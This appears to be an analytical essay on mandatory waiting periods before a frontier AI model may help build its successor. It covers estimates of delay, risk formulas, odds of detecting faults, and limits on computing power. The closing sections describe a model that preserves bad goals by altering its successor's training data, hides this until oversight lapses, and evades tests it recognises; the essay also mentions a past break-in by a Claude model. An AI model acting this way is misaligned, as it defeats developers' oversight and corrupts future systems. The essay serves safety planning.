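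A waiting period could slow AI progress and give faults time to appear. The size of the slowdown depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, while the number of faults found depends on what people do with the new model while they wait.

### How much time a wait would buy

The company continues its research with its previous model during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. The old model would then take 60 days to do what the new one could do in 50, so a 60-day wait loses 10 days of progress and a 14-day wait loses a little over two.

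A fixed wait slows research more when new models arrive more quickly. When a new model appears every 60 days, a 60-day wait keeps research one model behind. When one appears every 30 days, research is two models behind, and the best model could have done 60 days of that research in about 42 days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Lifland estimated the effect of both waits using the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI progress might accelerate. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the latest version of the model to the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

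| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are small because the model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. In these estimates, even the longer wait he wants the law to require would gain about four months.

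Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. If the rule covered only big improvements, companies could use many of the smaller ones without waiting. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Lifland also stresses that the results are medians of very wide ranges.

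One assumption can change the forecast by more than any of these waits would. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI quickly gets better at research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running. Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a similar model in which AI improves much more slowly at one part of that skill, recognising whether a good test result will lead to something useful in practice. Bodkin's model forecasts that AI will surpass top human experts in February 2029. With the AI Futures Project's assumption about this skill, the forecast moves twenty months earlier, to June 2027. The estimates of delay are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

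By this measure, the pretraining delay does even less. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during the delay and use them when pretraining begins. But this estimate doesn't measure the value of 18,000 repairs, and better security could prevent a theft or an escape regardless of when the next model arrives.

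### When an extra month lowers the risk

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it well. Gan gives a condition for when a month's delay lowers the total risk. Suppose that a company stops developing stronger models for a short time, continues its safety research, and then resumes the path it would have followed. The reduction in risk per month of delay is

v = m·A − w

Here *A* is the hazard still ahead, the chance of catastrophe per month added up over the rest of the path. A month of safety research removes roughly a fraction *m* of *A*. The current model stays in use during the pause, which adds a hazard of *w* per month. The pause lowers the risk if *m·A* is larger than *w*. If safety research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and waiting only adds danger.

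Gan's numerical scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. At the start *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.00235, which gives

v = 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117

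Safety research during a 12-month pause at the start would cut all later hazard to 35.6% of its previous level, leaving a cumulative hazard of 0.493. The current model adds 0.018 during the pause, for a total of 0.511. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls to 40%.

The fall from 75% to 40% is an assumption of the model, because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce it. The model is more informative about timing. The value of an extra month falls throughout the scenario and becomes negative after 15.9 months, just over two months before the end. By then the current AI model is dangerous, and little time remains in the scenario for new safety knowledge to reduce risk.

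If the hazard at every point were a tenth as large, *A* and *w* would shrink together and the value would change sign at the same time, so the timing does not depend on accepting a 75% risk. A lower *m* would make the value change sign earlier.

The risk also depends on what the company does during the pause. If it gave safety research the computers it normally uses to build stronger models, *m* would rise to 2.16 times its usual value, and the same 12 months would leave a 15% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%. If it used all its computers to serve customers, *m* would fall by half.

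Stronger models might also make safety research more productive, which would be a reason to pause later. Gan considers a case in which that productivity triples over the 18 months and half of what researchers learn from the first models no longer applies to the last. In that case, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is after 9.2 months. Compared with pausing at once, this lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

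Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a waiting period might reduce the risk. If the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate came as a single pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 62%. It would fall to about 71% with the 37 days from Anthropic's version. Both figures probably overstate the benefit, because companies continue to develop stronger models during a waiting period and most of the delay would build up late in the scenario, when an extra month reduces the risk by less.

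### How many faults would appear in time

A short wait might still be worthwhile if it revealed faults before the new model began work on its successor. Suppose a model has a serious fault and the time until someone notices it is exponentially distributed. The chance of noticing it during the wait is as follows.

| Mean time until someone notices | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 75% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
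| 60 days | 21% | 63% | 78% |
| 210 days | 6% | 25% | 35% |

If the mean is 60 days, Anthropic's wait would miss almost four faults in five. The last row assumes a mean of seven months, about how long the break-in by the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed. One case can't establish an average, but if the average is that long, even a 90-day wait would miss about two thirds of faults.

A waiting period without trouble is weak evidence of safety if it is short compared with the time faults take to appear. If the chance of a serious fault was 10% beforehand and such a fault takes 60 days on average to cause trouble, the chance falls to 8.1% after 14 days without trouble, 3.9% after 60 and 2.4% after 90.

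The risk also builds up from one model to the next. Suppose that each of six successive models has a 20% chance of a serious fault, which again takes an average of 60 days to come to light. With no wait, there is a 74% chance that at least one faulty model helps build its successor. A 14-day wait lowers this only to 64%, while 60 days lowers it to 37% and 90 days to 24%. These figures assume that the company holds a model back whenever it finds a serious fault.

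Regulators would have to choose the length of the waiting period before knowing how long faults take to appear, as doctors do when they choose an observation window. Wang's examples of faults that are hard to find quickly involve large groups of agents, very long tasks and models that remember earlier work. Some of these could set a minimum length for the wait. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on one task for 20 days, a 14-day wait can't reveal it, even with thousands of copies running at once.

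Using the model more can speed up the discovery of other faults. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that the public should have the model during the wait. Under his proposal, a company could use a model to build its successor only after at least 90 days of public use. The company could still take time to add safeguards before the release, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research.

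Patel expects that companies will otherwise keep their best models to themselves. Preparing a model for the public takes work that does not speed up the company's own research, and each release may provoke governments or people who fear for their jobs. Patel answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that if a company cannot trust its safeguards when the public uses a model, it should not trust that model to build a stronger one.

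That is a good reason to keep an unsafe model away from AI research, but a weaker reason to release it. A company might be able to watch a few hundred researchers closely even if it could not stop every criminal among millions of users. Public use would also reveal little about how the model behaves when helping to train another one, especially if the released model refuses such work. But Patel's version would give the company far more evidence about ordinary faults than it would get from a small safety team alone.

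### Whether 14 days is too short

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Anthropic's offer inadequate. If only six more generations of Claude remain before the company can no longer stop its AI, a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days, even with no progress during the waits. Häggström thinks six generations may be a large overestimate.

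The 84 days are a maximum because research continues with the older model during each wait. If each new model made research 20% faster, six waits would delay research by about 14 days in total. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 42 days, close to Gould and Bostock's figure of 37.

In Anthropic's defence, a trial can show whether a rule works before a government imposes it. Staff have to decide which tasks count as improving later models, and someone has to check that they follow the rule. Lifland calls the effect of 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in the practice. But a trial can provide this experience and still be too short to slow progress much or reveal many faults.

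Häggström's more fundamental objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. He argues that someone whose work may destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Competition gives Anthropic a reason to refuse, since rival American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, the AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-day wait delays full automation of AI research by only about two months. A company that considers the danger serious enough for a law should be able to explain why it can't adopt a wait longer than 14 days in the meantime.

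### Waiting compared with limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. In one example from Lifland and colleagues, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

In Gan's scenario, the company at full speed uses half its computing power to build stronger models. A regulator could delay the last milestone by a year by cutting that share to 7.7%, with 25% for safety research. The regulator could instead require the company to do its research with older models, which would have to be 21 months old.

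By Gan's equations, a two-month lag delays the last milestone by about two and a half months. Longer lags add less delay per extra month, because the company's computing power doubles every six months and even an old model can use it. Someone who wants a delay of years therefore has good reason to prefer a limit on computing power.

A waiting period has two advantages over a limit on computing power. First, the auditor mainly needs to know which model is doing the research, while a limit on computing power requires someone to decide how each calculation should count. A company could describe the same experiment as safety work or as capability work, which is why Lifland and colleagues would make it publish the code and results. Second, a waiting period stops the newest model from working on its successor from the first day, which a limit on computing power would allow. Governments could use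 both rules, limiting computing power to control the amount of research and requiring a waiting period to keep untested models out of it.

### What a wait means for the race with China

If only American companies wait, Chinese ones may catch up. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months. A rule that delayed the most capable AI by 3.5 to 5 months could use up most of a short lead.

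Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in America would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on answers from American models, and would have weaker models to copy and fewer advances to steal. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped completely, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the lead. The lead would then shrink by less than the length of the delay.

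The effect on foreign rivals depends on the rule. Amodei's wait restricts only research inside the company, so the company could still sell the new model at once, and a Chinese company could start to copy its answers. Patel's version would require the company to make the model public before using it to build a successor. American AI would advance more slowly, but the Chinese company could learn from the best available model.

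Lifland accepts that a national rule can't bring the risk very low. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so it would probably need an agreement with China. Amodei also wants talks with China, along with continued limits on its access to advanced chips. The objection applies only weakly to Anthropic's 14 days, because a delay of about five weeks is small compared with even a four-month lead.

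### Faults that wait for an opportunity

If delays are exponential, a fault is more likely to have appeared the longer the wait. But some faults appear only in a particular situation, like the faulty code at Google that did nothing until someone entered a policy with blank fields. Waiting reveals such a fault only if that situation arises during the wait.

A model might also reason about how its actions will affect future models, and act to protect its goals. That might do little harm if its goals were the ones its developers wanted, but it could also preserve bad goals.

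Good behavior during a waiting period would be almost no evidence that a new model won't try to pass a bad goal on to its successor, for example by altering the successor's training data. The wait keeps the model away from that work, so a model with a bad goal could behave perfectly for 14 or 90 days and get its first real opportunity on the day the wait ended.

The wait would still delay the point at which AI can sabotage research or shape the next model to suit itself, which Lifland and colleagues count as a benefit of using older models. But the benefit lasts only as long as the wait, unless people use the time to look for the fault.

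Testers could check for tampering by giving the model a copy of a real research project and asking it to prepare training data for a supposed successor. No real model would be trained on the data. If a faulty model tampered with the data in one of every 200 such tasks, 500 tests would have a 92% chance of catching it at least once, while a 90-day wait without such tests would have no chance of catching it.

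A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If the faulty model recognised four tests in five and did nothing wrong in those, the chance of catching it in 500 tests would drop to 39%. The testers would need 2,500 tests to get back to 92%. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would catch it, and the testers would need other evidence, such as signs in the model's written reasoning or its internal workings.

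Testers can run thousands of these tasks in parallel, so two weeks might be enough for many of them. Tests that closely resemble real research would probably take longer to prepare, but the company could prepare them before training ended. After the wait, it could introduce the model to research gradually, starting with tasks that people can check in full, so that people would be checking its work when it had its first real opportunities to cause harm.
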